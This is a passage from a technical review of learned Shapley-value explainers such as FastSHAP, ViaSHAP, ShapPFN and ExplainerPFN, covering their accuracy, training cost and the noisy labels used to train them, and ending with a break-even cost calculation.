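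The explainer's scores were still some way from exact. Their correlation with the reference values was nearly 0.8, which leaves more than a third of the variation in those values unexplained, and it was only about 0.7 for the other classes. The converged KernelSHAP values also did better in the deletion test, scoring 0.589 against the explainer's 0.691, so more accurate scores would have made the explanations noticeably better by this measure.

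### What a perfect explainer would still miss

*InstaSHAP* (Enouen and Liu, 2025) connects these explainers with an older type of model, the generalised additive model, which predicts the output as a constant plus a separate function of each feature. FastSHAP also adds up one term per feature, but each term can depend on the whole input, so income can count for more when the repayment history is good.

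InstaSHAP trains an additive model on FastSHAP's loss. The model can include terms for small groups of features, and a group's term counts only when the coalition contains the whole group. Dividing each group's term equally among its members, as in PolySHAP, then gives the Shapley values. Unlike FastSHAP, this explainer shows that 4 of the loan applicant's 10 points came from a combination of features.

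Each term has only a few inputs, so there is less to learn. On synthetic data with ten features, InstaSHAP came closer to the exact Shapley values than FastSHAP did throughout training. The restriction hurts when the explained model relies on larger groups of features than the explainer includes.

The theory in *InstaSHAP* points to a limit that better training can't remove. Enouen and Liu prove that Shapley values are enough to answer every question about a family of models only if no model in it has interactions. For example, a lender's network that added 6 points for income and 4 for repayment history would have the same Shapley values as the network in the loan game. Losing the good income would lower the applicant's total by 6 points under the additive network and 8 under the other, but nobody could tell from the Shapley values which drop to expect.

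As a practical check, they suggest training an additive model on the same data. If it matches the original model's accuracy, interactions matter little and users can generally trust the Shapley values. In their tests, small groups of features were enough for tables but not for images:

| Task | Neural network | Single features only | With small groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hourly bicycle hire, variation left unexplained | 6.6% | 17.4% | 6.2% |
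| Tree species, accuracy | 80.4% | 72.4% | 82.2% |
| 200 bird species in photographs, accuracy | 65.0% | 33.2% | 46.8% |

For the birds, the groups were squares of 3 × 3 patches. Enouen and Liu read the gap as strong evidence that Shapley values oversimplify image classifiers, though they also note that a different additive architecture might narrow it. The check seems stricter than necessary. It requires a patch to have the same effect in every photograph, whereas a patch's Shapley value can vary with the rest of the picture. An image classifier could fail the check even if a separate additive rule described its behaviour on each photograph quite well.

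### Cheaper training

ViT Shapley trains a surrogate and an explainer, each as large as the classifier. On two graphics cards, training the explainer took about 19 hours for ImageNette and 60 hours for MURA. *Gnothi Seauton* (2024) introduces AutoGnothi, which leaves the classifier unchanged and attaches a small side network to it. The side network has as many layers as the classifier, but each is an eighth or a quarter as wide. It takes in the classifier's internal features layer by layer and turns them into attributions. Training updates only the side network, so it doesn't need to send gradients back through the classifier.

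For a standard-size vision transformer on ImageNette, this reduced the explainer's trainable parameters from 105 million to 2.4 million and its training memory by 77%. Producing a prediction and its explanation took 53 milliseconds instead of 95, because the two share most of their computation. Explanation quality was about the same, with a deletion score of 0.795 versus 0.812 for ViT Shapley.

Such small differences deserve little weight. Covert and colleagues reported 0.691 for ViT Shapley on the same dataset and size of network, so the gap between the two studies is about seven times the gap between the two methods. The error bound applies to any explainer that satisfies efficiency and doesn't show that a small one will reach a low loss. The evidence for that is experimental, although *Gnothi Seauton* presents the bound as a guarantee that the side network can match a full explainer.

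Two simpler designs did worse. Training only a new output head on the frozen classifier raised the deletion score by 0.141, which suggests that the classifier's final features don't hold enough information about where the evidence is. Training one network to both predict and explain raised the score by 0.142 and lowered the classifier's accuracy by 4%, since the two tasks often pulled the shared weights in opposite directions. This joint training also changed the model that the explanations were supposed to describe.

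AutoGnothi saves memory but still evaluates the model on new coalitions at every training step, which is the main obstacle for very large models. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, completes these evaluations before training the explainer. For each training input, it evaluates the model on a fixed number of coalitions, stores the results and solves the KernelSHAP regression. The explainer then learns to predict these solutions without the large model in memory. The method handled inputs with 802 features for Qwen3-VL-8B, which has about 8 billion parameters.

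The study proves that learning from solved regressions is closely related to FastSHAP. Among predictions with the right sum, minimising FastSHAP's loss on the stored coalitions is the same as minimising a weighted distance to the regression's solution. The solution therefore contains everything the explainer can learn from the stored coalitions, and researchers can retrain the explainer many times without evaluating the model again. However, the sampling error in each solution stays fixed throughout training, whereas FastSHAP averages it out by drawing new coalitions each time an input is reused.

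## Training an explainer on precomputed attributions

Solving the KernelSHAP regressions in advance is one case of a more general approach, which is to run any attribution method on a set of training inputs, store the results as labels, and train a network to predict them from the inputs. The loss is usually the squared distance between prediction and label. The labels don't have to be Shapley values, and training needs neither FastSHAP's objective nor further runs of the explained model.

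The main decision is how much computation to use for each label. The earliest work either chose scores that take little computation or did the extra computation needed for accurate ones. Later work found that very inaccurate Shapley estimates can be good enough for training, as long as their errors average to zero.

### Three early choices of label

*CXPlain* (Schwab and Karlen, 2019) uses the labels that take the least computation. It hides one feature of an input at a time, measures how much the model's loss rises, and divides each rise by the total to get that feature's score. This takes one evaluation per feature plus one for the complete input, or 197 for an image with 196 patches. Computing the loss requires the correct answer, which is available for training data. The trained explainer predicts the scores for new inputs, whose correct answers are not yet known.

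In the loan game, with the drop in score replacing the rise in loss, hiding income lowers the score by 8 points, hiding repayment history lowers it by 6, and hiding the postcode leaves it unchanged. The label is (0.57, 0.43, 0), whereas the Shapley values split the credit 0.6 to 0.4 between income and repayment history. The shares differ because removing either feature destroys the whole interaction, so both get full credit for the same 4 points. Conversely, when two features carry the same information, hiding either one alone changes little, so both get low scores.

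Schwab and Karlen also trained several explainers on resampled data and used the spread of their scores to measure uncertainty. This spread correlated strongly with the explainers' accuracy on new inputs.

In *Efficient Explanations from Empirical Explainers*, Schwarzenberg, Feldhus and Möller (2021) trained explainers to predict the attributions of slower methods. They used four text classifiers, computing the target attributions with Integrated Gradients (20 or 25 steps) for two and permutation sampling (20 orders) for the other two. Each explainer started as a copy of the classifier with a new output layer. For a classifier that judges whether one sentence contradicts another, computing the target attributions for just under 100,000 texts took more than 600 GPU hours, and training the explainer took less than 7. The explainer then processed about 10,000 test texts in 2 minutes, compared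 with 48 hours for permutation sampling, partly because only the explainer was implemented to process texts in batches.

To judge the explainer's accuracy, they reran each original method with fewer samples than the labels had used, and found how many it needed to come closer to the labels than the explainer did. Integrated Gradients needed 6 of its 20 steps on film reviews and 18 of 25 on news. Permutation sampling needed 11 of 20 orders on the sentence pairs, and on a paraphrase dataset even 19 orders were not enough. This can happen because labels from 20 random orders contain noise, and so does a new run with 19 orders. An explainer trained on many labels can average out their noise and so be closer to the labels than the new run is.

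In one conspicuous error, the explainer gave the word "tormented" in a positive film review a strongly negative score, although Integrated Gradients had given it a score near zero. Schwarzenberg and colleagues suspect that the explainer had learned how such words usually affect the classifier, and that this outweighed the context. They also point out that an explainer can't be more faithful than the method it copies. For a sampling method, the limit is the faithfulness of the value the samples converge to, not that of the noisy labels.

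Chuang, Wang and colleagues (2023) designed *CoRTX* to need fewer precomputed attributions. Its explainer first trains without any. For each input, it creates masked versions (300 for the bankruptcy data), picks the one whose model output is closest to the original's, and learns to give these two similar representations and other inputs different ones. This assumes that a masked version with nearly the same output should have nearly the same explanation. A theorem in the paper bounds the difference between the two explanations, but the bound contains a term that remains even when the outputs are identical, so the support for this assumption is mainly experimental.

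A final layer then learns from labels for a fraction of the training inputs. The labels were exact Shapley values for the census data, permutation sampling with reversed orders for the bankruptcy data, and KernelSHAP for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. With labels for 25% of the census inputs, CoRTX was about as accurate as permutation sampling with 512 evaluations or KernelSHAP with 1,024. Once more than 5% of the inputs had labels, both CoRTX and a plain explainer trained on the same labels beat FastSHAP on the tabular data. Chuang and colleagues conclude that a few high-quality labels are more useful than the rough estimates FastSHAP learns from. But they compared the methods by the share of inputs with labels rather than by total model evaluations, and each exact census label takes 8,192 evaluations.

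### Unstable explanations of text

Accurate labels take especially long to compute for text. In *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification*, Yang, Yin and colleagues (2023) explained 500 texts from each of two datasets, using five random seeds per text. One model judged whether Yelp reviews were positive, and the other judged how pairs of sentences were logically related (the MNLI dataset). Both were built on the language model BERT. With 200 coalitions, a common choice, KernelSHAP took 3.47 seconds per review, and two runs on the same review shared only about one of their five top-ranked words.

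The table gives rank correlations, which are 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The reference values come from permutation sampling with 25 orders. All columns except the last are for Yelp.

| Method | Seconds per text | Correlation between seeds | Top-five words shared | Correlation with reference | Same, MNLI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KernelSHAP, 25 coalitions | 1.92 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
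| KernelSHAP, 200 | 3.47 | 0.16 | 1.09 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| KernelSHAP, 2,000 | 33.4 | 0.37 | 2.45 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| KernelSHAP, 8,000 | 123 | 0.63 | 3.73 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Permutation sampling, 25 orders | 184 | 0.84 | 3.41 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| FastSHAP | – | – | – | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Learned explainer | under 0.05 | – | – | 0.61 | 0.42 |

Rankings were less stable for longer texts, and the decline was already clear at 20 tokens (words or parts of words). Rankings could be unstable even when the squared error between runs was small. With 25 coalitions, the mean squared difference between runs with different seeds rounded to 0.00, but their rankings were almost unrelated.

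Yang and colleagues trained a BERT network to predict the attribution scores from permutation sampling with 25 orders. They computed labels for 25,000 Yelp reviews and took 9,815 for MNLI from an existing collection. About 5,000 reviews were enough for good accuracy, but computing even that many labels takes roughly 255 GPU hours, at 184 seconds each.

The trained explainer was much more accurate than KernelSHAP with 200 coalitions and up to 60 times faster. Compared with KernelSHAP with 2,000 coalitions, it was less accurate on MNLI but more accurate on Yelp, where its correlation with the reference values was 0.61 against KernelSHAP's 0.51. Yang and colleagues' description of it as the less accurate of the two therefore holds only for MNLI. These correlations slightly understate the explainer's accuracy because the reference values are also noisy. Judging by how well two reference runs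 agree, even exact Shapley values would reach a correlation of only about 0.92 on Yelp and 0.87 on MNLI.

The explainer was only about as accurate as a very short run of permutation sampling, which reached 0.60 on Yelp with three random orders and 0.41 on MNLI with two. But three orders would still take about 22 seconds per review.

The explainer's reported squared errors are harder to interpret. On Yelp, its error was 0.0000045, hundreds of times smaller than the noise in the reference values. No explainer can predict random noise, so this figure is probably on a different scale from the others.

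A trained explainer always gives the same scores for the same text, but those scores depend partly on the random seed used in training. When Yang and colleagues retrained one on the same data with different seeds, the rankings had a correlation of 0.76 on Yelp and 0.77 on MNLI. Users see stable scores partly because they see the result of only one training run.

Sampling can also start from the learned scores. Adding the credits from two random orders to these scores raised the correlation on Yelp from 0.61 to 0.64, while two orders alone reached 0.52. With five orders, the learned scores made little difference (0.71 compared with 0.69).

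FastSHAP performed poorly in these tests. The language models used so much memory that Yang and colleagues could train it only with small batches and 32 coalitions per text. They blame the poor results on the noise in such small samples, but noise alone does not necessarily make training fail.

### Why noisy labels can be enough

Covert, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Amortization*, deliberately train on cheap, noisy labels. Suppose the training set contains many applicants identical to the one in the loan game, and each label comes from a single random order. About half of the labels for income are 4 and half are 8. The explainer has to give all these applicants the same score c, so its average squared error is

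½(c − 4)² + ½(c − 8)² = (c − 6)² + 4

The error is smallest at c = 6, the exact Shapley value, even though no label equals 6. The remaining error of 4 is the variance of the labels, which doesn't depend on what the explainer predicts. Real applicants are rarely identical, but a network that gives similar applicants similar scores averages over their labels in much the same way.

If the labelling method instead always adds income first, every label is (4, 6, 0). Its squared distance from the exact values (6, 4, 0) is 8, the same as for a label from a random order. But the explainer now learns (4, 6, 0), and no amount of data labelled this way will correct the error.

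The general result uses four averages over inputs:

- L is the true loss, the squared distance between the predictions and the exact values.
- L̃ is the noisy loss, the squared distance between the predictions and the labels.
- N is the variance of the labels around their own mean for each input.
- B is the squared bias, the squared distance between that mean and the exact values.

Covert and colleagues prove that

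(√(L̃ − N) − √B)² ≤ L ≤ (√(L̃ − N) + √B)²

L̃ − N is the squared distance between the predictions and the mean labels. The bound follows from the triangle inequality, since a prediction's distance from the exact value is at most its distance from the mean label plus the mean label's distance from the exact value. If the labels are unbiased, B is 0 and L = L̃ − N. With random orders in the loan game, N is 8, so an explainer that predicts (5.5, 3.5, 1) has a noisy loss of 9.5 and a true loss of 1.5. If income always comes first, N is 0 and B is 8. An explainer that fits these labels perfectly has a noisy loss of 0, and both sides of the bound equal 8.

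With unbiased labels, users can also estimate the explainer's error, L, by subtracting the label noise, N, from the measured loss. They can estimate N by labelling some held-out inputs twice, because the average squared distance between two independent labels is 2N. The estimate of L becomes unreliable when N is much larger than L, since it is then a small difference between two large numbers. Finding the error from FastSHAP's loss would instead require the loss of the exact Shapley values, which is unknown.

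Variance makes learning slower. For a linear explainer trained by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights after each randomly drawn example, Covert and colleagues prove that after T steps the expected excess loss L̃ − N is at most

C · (N′ + K) / (T + 1)

Here N′ is the label variance, with large inputs counted more heavily, and C and K depend on the data and the size of the best weights. Noisier labels therefore require more steps but don't change the result. Covert and colleagues expect the same pattern for neural networks, though the proof doesn't cover them.

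The theorem also assumes a new random label at every step. In the experiments, each training input kept the same label throughout training, so a large network could eventually memorise the noise. To guard against this, Covert and colleagues kept the version of the network with the lowest loss on separate validation inputs.

### Labels from 512 evaluations

The main experiment used a vision transformer classifier and 9,469 training photographs from ImageNette, each divided into 196 patches. Covert and colleagues used a sampling method to estimate one set of attributions per image, then trained an explainer on these estimates, starting from the classifier's weights. They computed reference values for 100 images by running KernelSHAP with a million coalitions per image.

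The labels that took the least computation came from KernelSHAP with 512 coalitions, fewer than three per patch. An explainer trained on them was about as accurate as KernelSHAP with 20,000 coalitions, roughly 40 times as many. More accurate labels improved the explainer further. Across the different amounts of computation used for labels, its accuracy matched that of KernelSHAP with 10,000 to 40,000 coalitions. Labels from permutation sampling worked similarly well. The explainers also remained accurate on images that were not used in training.

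Training an explainer on labels from SGD-Shapley, a third sampling method, failed. SGD-Shapley solves the Shapley regression approximately, by gradient steps, which leaves a considerable bias. Its estimates often had the lowest squared error of the three methods, but the explainer trained on them did worse than the labels themselves on all four measures: squared error, two kinds of correlation, and how often the scores had the right sign.

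When an explainer is less accurate than the labels it was trained on, bias in the labels can't be the whole reason. A label's squared error is B + N on average, where B is the squared bias and N is the variance of the noise. An explainer that learned the mean labels perfectly would have an error of only B, so a less accurate explainer must also have fitted its labels poorly.

KernelSHAP is also biased, but the bias shrinks as the number of coalitions grows, and with 512 coalitions it was evidently small enough for the estimates to work as labels. RegressionMSR, a newer estimator, is unbiased when it holds out coalitions in turn, so its estimates should also be suitable as labels. Better sampling methods would then improve both learned explainers and per-input computation.

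The 40-fold speed-up doesn't count the computation used for training, so Covert and colleagues also compared the explainer with KernelSHAP using equal total computation. One pass through the training set took as much computation as 3.65 classifier evaluations per image, so 50 passes took as much as about 183. They ran KernelSHAP with 2,440 coalitions per image, its default for 196 features. For the explainer, they used 2,257 coalitions per image to compute the training labels and spent the remaining computation on training.

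On the training images themselves, the explainer had the lower error for every training set from 250 to 10,000 images, and its advantage grew with the size of the set. Training an explainer can thus be worthwhile even for someone who only wants to explain a fixed collection of images and already has noisy estimates for all of them. On new images, the explainer still had the lower error for most training set sizes.

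These results show that labels don't have to be accurate, although accuracy helps, as CoRTX found. With a fixed budget, one can label many inputs roughly or a few inputs well, and Covert and colleagues leave open which is better. The ImageNette results favor starting with rough labels, particularly when inputs are plentiful and exact values are impractical to compute.

### Why FastSHAP does about as well

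On ImageNette, FastSHAP and label regression had similar errors at every level of total computation. FastSHAP was slightly more accurate at the highest level, and both were far more accurate than running KernelSHAP on each image. The practical advantages of label regression are that its loss is simpler and it can use any unbiased estimator.

In *Fast Shapley Value Estimation*, Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2023) show that training with FastSHAP's loss is closely related to training on precomputed Shapley values. They rewrite the loss as a constant plus a weighted squared distance from the exact Shapley values. When the attributions have the correct sum, the weighted distance is proportional to the ordinary squared distance, as in the error bound for ViT Shapley.

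Regression on unbiased labels therefore minimises the same quantity as FastSHAP with normalisation, apart from a constant and a scale factor. The two methods differ in how noisy each training step is.

Zhang and colleagues find that the sampling methods also share a common form. Permutation sampling and a version of KernelSHAP both compute weighted sums of the outputs v(S) over randomly drawn coalitions S and then apply a linear transformation. They differ in the weights and in the probability of drawing each coalition.

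From this they derive SimSHAP, which computes new labels during training instead of storing them. It draws coalitions with the same probabilities as KernelSHAP. Each one contributes the following to the label:

- γ(d − |S|) · v(S) for every feature in S
- −γ|S| · v(S) for every feature outside S

The constant γ depends only on the number of features. SimSHAP averages these contributions over the sampled coalitions and adds an equal share of v(all) − v(none) to every feature. The resulting label is unbiased, so the explainer's output needs no normalisation.

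These labels can be extremely noisy. In the loan game, where γ is 1, a label based only on the coalition {income, repayment history} is (13.3, 13.3, −16.7), although the postcode's true value is 0. All six coalitions are equally likely, and their labels average exactly (6, 4, 0).

SimSHAP was about as accurate as FastSHAP on the census, news and bankruptcy data and took 33% to 53% less time to train. On CIFAR-10, however, SimSHAP took 324 minutes to train, compared with 98 for FastSHAP. Zhang and colleagues attribute the longer time to the larger number of coalitions that images require.

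The noise probably contributes too. SimSHAP's labels vary with the size of v(S), while FastSHAP's updates depend on the difference between v(S) and the predicted sum, which shrinks as the explainer improves, except where features interact.

### Scores with uneven scales

Covert and colleagues also applied noisy labels to data valuation, which scores training examples by how much they improve a model. The resulting scores correlated above 0.9 with near-exact ones, using only 50 samples per example. Two other kinds of feature attribution, Banzhaf values and LIME, were harder.

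A Banzhaf value averages a feature's marginal contribution over all coalitions with equal weight. Most coalitions of 196 patches contain about half of them. If half of a photograph is enough to recognise the object, adding one more patch changes almost nothing. Most images therefore have Banzhaf values close to zero, while a few have much larger ones. LIME has the same problem because its regression also relies mainly on coalitions of about half the patches. Shapley values vary less in scale, partly because they must add up to v(all) − v(none).

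Because the scale is uneven, the few images with large scores dominate the squared error. An explainer can reduce its loss by fitting those images and predicting nearly zero for the rest. The explainer for the Banzhaf values did this, and it had a lower squared error than its labels but ranked the patches less accurately.

Covert and colleagues then rescaled every label to have length 1. The explainer ranked the patches better than its labels did, but had a higher squared error. Rescaling introduces a bias because the length of a noisy label includes its noise. For LIME, the improvement in ranking was modest and appeared mainly with the noisiest labels.

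## Building the explanation into the predictor, or pre-training one explainer for many datasets

All the learned explainers so far are separate from the model they explain. *Gnothi Seauton* trained one network with separate outputs for predicting and explaining, but performance on both tasks fell. Alkhatib, Bresson and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction via Shapley Value Regression*, use the same outputs for both. Their network, ViaSHAP, produces one contribution per feature and adds them up to make its prediction. If it outputs 6 points for income, 4 for repayment history and 0 for the postcode, the applicant's score is 10.

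### Training a network to predict by adding up contributions

The sum alone doesn't make the contributions meaningful. A network that always put the whole score on income, (10, 0, 0), would make the same predictions. ViaSHAP therefore adds FastSHAP's regression error to the usual prediction loss:

loss = prediction error + β · [v(S) − v(none) − φ(S)]²

FastSHAP takes v(S) from a finished model, while ViaSHAP computes it from the network being trained. ViaSHAP sets the features outside S to their averages, runs the network again and adds up its outputs. With 32 coalitions per input, training took about four times as long as without the extra loss term.

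Training can now lower the second term either by moving the contributions closer to the Shapley values or by changing the network so that its features interact less. In the loan game, the exact Shapley values (6, 4, 0) leave an average error of 8/3 because income and repayment history interact. FastSHAP can't remove that error, but ViaSHAP can by learning a model in which the effects of the two features add up. The Shapley loss thus favours additive models, and only the prediction loss counteracts this when the data support an interaction.

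Alkhatib and colleagues prove that a perfectly trained network outputs its own exact Shapley values. The result holds even without their proof's assumption that the Shapley loss reaches zero, which only a model without interactions can achieve. Moving credit between features without changing the sum doesn't change any prediction, so it doesn't change v. At the optimum, no such move can lower the regression error, so the attributions must be the Shapley values, which have the smallest error for a given sum. This argument requires that the network be flexible enough and output 0 when all features are hidden, though a variant with a learned constant relaxes the second condition.

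The Shapley loss, which pushes the model towards additivity, did little visible harm to its predictions. Alkhatib and colleagues compared ViaSHAP with two tree ensembles, XGBoost and random forests, on 25 tabular datasets, using default settings for all. They measured AUC, the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. The best version of ViaSHAP had the highest average rank, though its lead over the tree ensembles was not statistically significant. Compared with the same network trained without the Shapley loss, it did better on 15 datasets and worse on six, mostly by less than 0.01.

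That version uses a Kolmogorov–Arnold network, which learns a curve instead of a single weight for each connection. Versions built from small standard networks predicted worse than all the competitors.

To test ViaSHAP's explanations, Alkhatib and colleagues compared them with the values KernelSHAP gave for the same models once it had converged. They measured agreement with R², which is 1 for a perfect match and can be negative for a very poor one. R² was above 0.85 on 21 of the 25 datasets. The other four had between 27 and 220 features, and the one with 220 had the lowest R², 0.33. FastSHAP, trained to explain the same ViaSHAP models, came closer to KernelSHAP's values than ViaSHAP did on only four datasets. Explaining the predictions for 1,000 people in the census data took 57 seconds with KernelSHAP and 0.003 seconds with ViaSHAP.

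These results depend on filling hidden features with their averages. With random replacement, AUC on the census data fell from 0.919 to 0.888 and R² from 0.95 to −0.78. Alkhatib and colleagues do not determine why. Even if random replacement worked, switching value functions would require retraining the predictor.

### One network for many tables

ViaSHAP has to be trained on each new dataset. Tabular foundation models, of which TabPFN is the best known, avoid this by pre-training on a huge number of synthetic tables. The model takes a new table as context, with the rows whose answers are known followed by the rows to predict, and returns the predictions in one forward pass without changing its weights.

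*Real-Time Explanations for Tabular Foundation Models* (Sena and Azevedo, 2026) combines this with ViaSHAP's design. Its network, ShapPFN, outputs one base score for all the rows to predict and, for each row, one contribution per feature. A row's prediction is again the sum of the base score and the row's contributions. The Shapley loss uses random replacement, which worked here although it had failed in ViaSHAP. Pre-training used 256,000 synthetic datasets with two to five features each and took 50 minutes, compared with about 4 minutes for nanoTabPFN, the small version of TabPFN that ShapPFN builds on.

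On 45 classification datasets, ShapPFN had an average AUC of 0.848, the same as nanoTabPFN. Random forests reached 0.851 and the full-size TabPFN 0.872. The Shapley loss therefore did not reduce accuracy at this small scale, but nobody has shown the same for a model as strong as TabPFN.

Sena and Azevedo compared the explanations with KernelSHAP's on 14 datasets with 5 to 11 columns, explaining 50 rows of each and giving KernelSHAP 150 background rows. R² averaged 0.963 with the Shapley loss and 0.179 without it.

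KernelSHAP took an average of 610 seconds per dataset and ShapPFN 0.06 seconds, but a few slow datasets account for most of that gap. The speedup ranged from 88 to about 50,000 times, with a geometric mean of 1,364, and was below 1,000 on half of the datasets. KernelSHAP is also no longer the strongest alternative, and these tables have so few features that one can evaluate every coalition.

### A visible sum with hidden terms

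Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026) note in *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* that ShapPFN adds up feature contributions but uses a transformer to compute each one, with no explicit rule for the feature. The contribution of income, for example, can depend on every other feature and on the whole context table, whereas in a generalised additive model it is a curve that anyone can plot.

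Their own method, TICL3, gives each applicant an explicit linear rule. It fits one linear model to a foundation model's predictions for the whole dataset. For each new applicant, it finds the training rows whose representations in the foundation model are most similar to the applicant's, and fits a second linear model to the shared model's errors on those rows. The two models together make the prediction. A feature's contribution is its coefficient times the distance of its value from the mean, which is the exact Shapley value for that linear rule under random replacement.

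But the rule depends on the applicant. A different income would select different neighbours and so produce different coefficients, and the contributions don't show this effect. TICL3 scored 1.1 percentage points lower than TabICLv2, the foundation model it uses, over 386 classification evaluations.

*Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (Miftachov, Charron and Valentin, 2026) explains predictions using training examples instead of features. It replaces the last layer of a tabular foundation model so that each prediction is a weighted average of the training labels. A lender could see which past applicants determined a score, but not how much income contributed to it. On 55 datasets, the modified model was about as accurate as existing foundation models.

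### Explaining a model without querying it

A rejected applicant or an outside auditor often can't run the lender's model. *ExplainerPFN* (Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026) pre-trains a network for this situation. The network takes a table of applicants with the model's prediction for each, and estimates an attribution for every feature of every applicant.

They generate each pre-training task in three steps:

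1. Draw a random causal graph and use it to generate a synthetic table.
2. Train a small neural network on that table.
3. Compute the network's Shapley values, exactly if there are few features and by permutation sampling otherwise.

ExplainerPFN learns to predict Shapley values from the table and the predictions. It needs no further training for a real dataset. A final correction makes each row's attributions add up to the right total.

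The difficulty is that two models can agree on every row of a table for different reasons. Take the removal company from Merrick and Taly's example, whose data contain no women who lift well. One model recommends every man. Another recommends anyone who is a man or a good lifter. They give the same output for every applicant in the data, and would disagree only about a woman who lifts well. For a man who lifts well, the exact Shapley values are:

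| Model | Random replacement: male | Random replacement: lifting | Conditional: male | Conditional: lifting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every man | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Men and good lifters | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

ExplainerPFN receives identical inputs for the two models, so it must return identical scores. If the target is random replacement, the scores must be wrong for at least one of the models. An auditor can't learn from them whether the company would turn away a strong woman. Conditional values don't have this problem because they depend only on the data distribution and the predictions for realistic inputs, so with enough data one could in principle recover them without access to the model.

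Fonseca and Stoyanovich accept that their explainer can't recover the explained model's own values. They describe its output as a posterior mean, the average attribution over the models that could have produced these predictions, weighted by how common such models were in pre-training. They call this "true to the data", the term Chen, Janizek and colleagues used for conditional values, but the posterior mean may differ from those values. If pre-training had made both hiring models equally likely and used random replacement for its labels, the average would be 0.075 for being male and 0.025 for lifting, which matches neither model under either value function.

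In tests on 11 datasets, ExplainerPFN's correlation with the Shapley values of a random forest ranged from 0.10 to 0.90. Fonseca and Stoyanovich also gave an ordinary TabPFN a few rows with their true Shapley values and had it predict the rest. Averaging their results over the datasets gives:

| Method | True explanations supplied | Average correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ExplainerPFN | 0 | 0.44 |
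| TabPFN | 2 | 0.03 |
| TabPFN | 4 | 0.38 |
| TabPFN | 6 | 0.43 |
| TabPFN | 8 | 0.47 |
| TabPFN | 10 | 0.55 |

Explaining without querying the model therefore worked about as well as having six or seven true explanations. The averages don't support the paper's claim that two examples are enough for high fidelity. Anyone who can get ten explanations from the model's owner would probably do better to use those instead.

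In a four-feature case study on public health insurance in Alabama, the correlation was 0.32. ExplainerPFN mostly got the direction of each effect right but greatly overestimated the importance of age. It also gets worse with more features. Fonseca and Stoyanovich recommend it as a "triage tool" for cases where nobody can query the model, which seems right to me given these results.

### Using a foundation model to compute v

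Foundation models can also speed up per-instance explanations of an existing model. A surrogate estimates the conditional expectation v(S) with one network for all coalitions S. Training a separate regression model for each coalition is usually more accurate but takes much longer. TabPFN can estimate v(S) without further training. Its input consists of the training rows with only the columns in S, the explained model's outputs as targets, and the applicant as the row to predict.

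Rundel, Kobialka and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for TabPFN*, had used a similar procedure to explain TabPFN, with the real outcomes as labels. This gives the prediction TabPFN would make if the dataset had never included the hidden columns. Replacing the real outcomes with the outputs of the model being explained extends the procedure to any model.

*Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* tests this on real datasets with 7 to 14 features. The error is the average squared difference between the model's full prediction and the estimate of v(S). The true conditional expectation has the lowest expected error by this measure, though not zero.

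| Dataset (features) | Explained model | TabPFN | Best other method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abalone (8) | Projection pursuit regression (smooth) | 1.142 | 1.180 |
| Diabetes (10) | Partial least squares (linear) | 0.125 | 0.126 |
| Wine (11) | Random forest | 0.129 | 0.071 |
| Census (14) | CatBoost (tree ensemble) | 0.029 | 0.026 |

TabPFN did best when the explained model was smooth. The study describes it as slightly worse for tree-based models, but on the wine data it was not much better than linear regression, which had an error of 0.146. Fitting a separate random forest for each coalition worked far better on that data. The regression model seems to work better when it resembles the explained model.

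On the abalone data, TabPFN took 4 minutes, and the next most accurate method, a generative network, took about 12 hours. TabPFN ran on a graphics card and the other methods on ordinary processors, so the times aren't directly comparable. A much simpler method, fitting a projection pursuit regression for each coalition, also took about 4 minutes and had an error of 1.185. For 162 people in the census data, TabPFN took three days and another method took 35. Using a single forward pass instead of averaging eight cut TabPFN's time to about 11 hours with almost no loss of accuracy.

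Most of that time goes into evaluating all 16,384 coalitions, which the study does to avoid sampling error. In practice, one could combine TabPFN with an estimator such as Leverage SHAP. Giving TabPFN the full table once and marking the hidden columns as missing took even longer on the census data and produced errors four to six times as large on the abalone data. The likely reason is that few tables in its pre-training had entire columns missing.

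### The price of a built-in explanation

ViaSHAP, ShapPFN and TICL3 explain only their own predictions. A lender that already uses XGBoost would have to replace it, test the new model and perhaps get it approved, and the new explanations would not cover decisions the old model made. The replacement can also be less accurate. On a dataset of electricity prices, ViaSHAP's AUC was 0.930 and XGBoost's was 0.973. ViaSHAP also needs a model that trains by backpropagation, which rules out standard tree ensembles.

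Almost all the evidence comes from tables, mostly with few columns. The main exception is a test of ViaSHAP on CIFAR-10's small photographs. Removing the top-ranked half of the features reduced a ResNet50 classifier's score to 0.554 with ViaSHAP's built-in explanations and to 0.778 with FastSHAP's, so ViaSHAP identified the important features better. Alkhatib and colleagues didn't compare these classifiers with ordinary versions of the same networks, so we don't know how building in the explanation affects accuracy on images.

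## When does training an explainer pay for itself?

A learned explainer produces each explanation in milliseconds, but training it may take hours or days. Training is wasteful for a single loan decision but probably worthwhile for a lender that must explain every decision for years. The break-even point is the number of explanations at which training and using the explainer takes as much computation as computing each explanation separately.

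The learned approach has up to three fixed costs: training a surrogate (S), computing labels (L) and training the explainer (E). FastSHAP needs no labels, and some methods need no surrogate. Each explanation then adds a small cost a. A per-instance method has no training cost but spends c on every explanation. The totals for n explanations are

learned: S + L + E + a·n
per-instance: c·n

and they are equal at

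n* = (S + L + E) / (c − a)

If c is no larger than a, training never saves computation. If the per-instance method also runs on a surrogate, S is in both totals and cancels. When the per-instance method is a sampler, a is tiny compared with c, so the break-even point n* is roughly the fixed computation divided by c. A sampler that needs half as many evaluations therefore roughly doubles n*.

### FastSHAP's published times

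Jethani and colleagues timed FastSHAP and several other methods on image classifiers, using one graphics card and 196 regions per image. For Imagenette, training the surrogate and the explainer took 146.49 minutes, and explaining 1,000 images then took 0.04 minutes. KernelSHAP took 1,089.5 minutes per 1,000 images, or about 65 seconds each. Training therefore pays off after

146.49 / (1.0895 − 0.00004) ≈ 135 images

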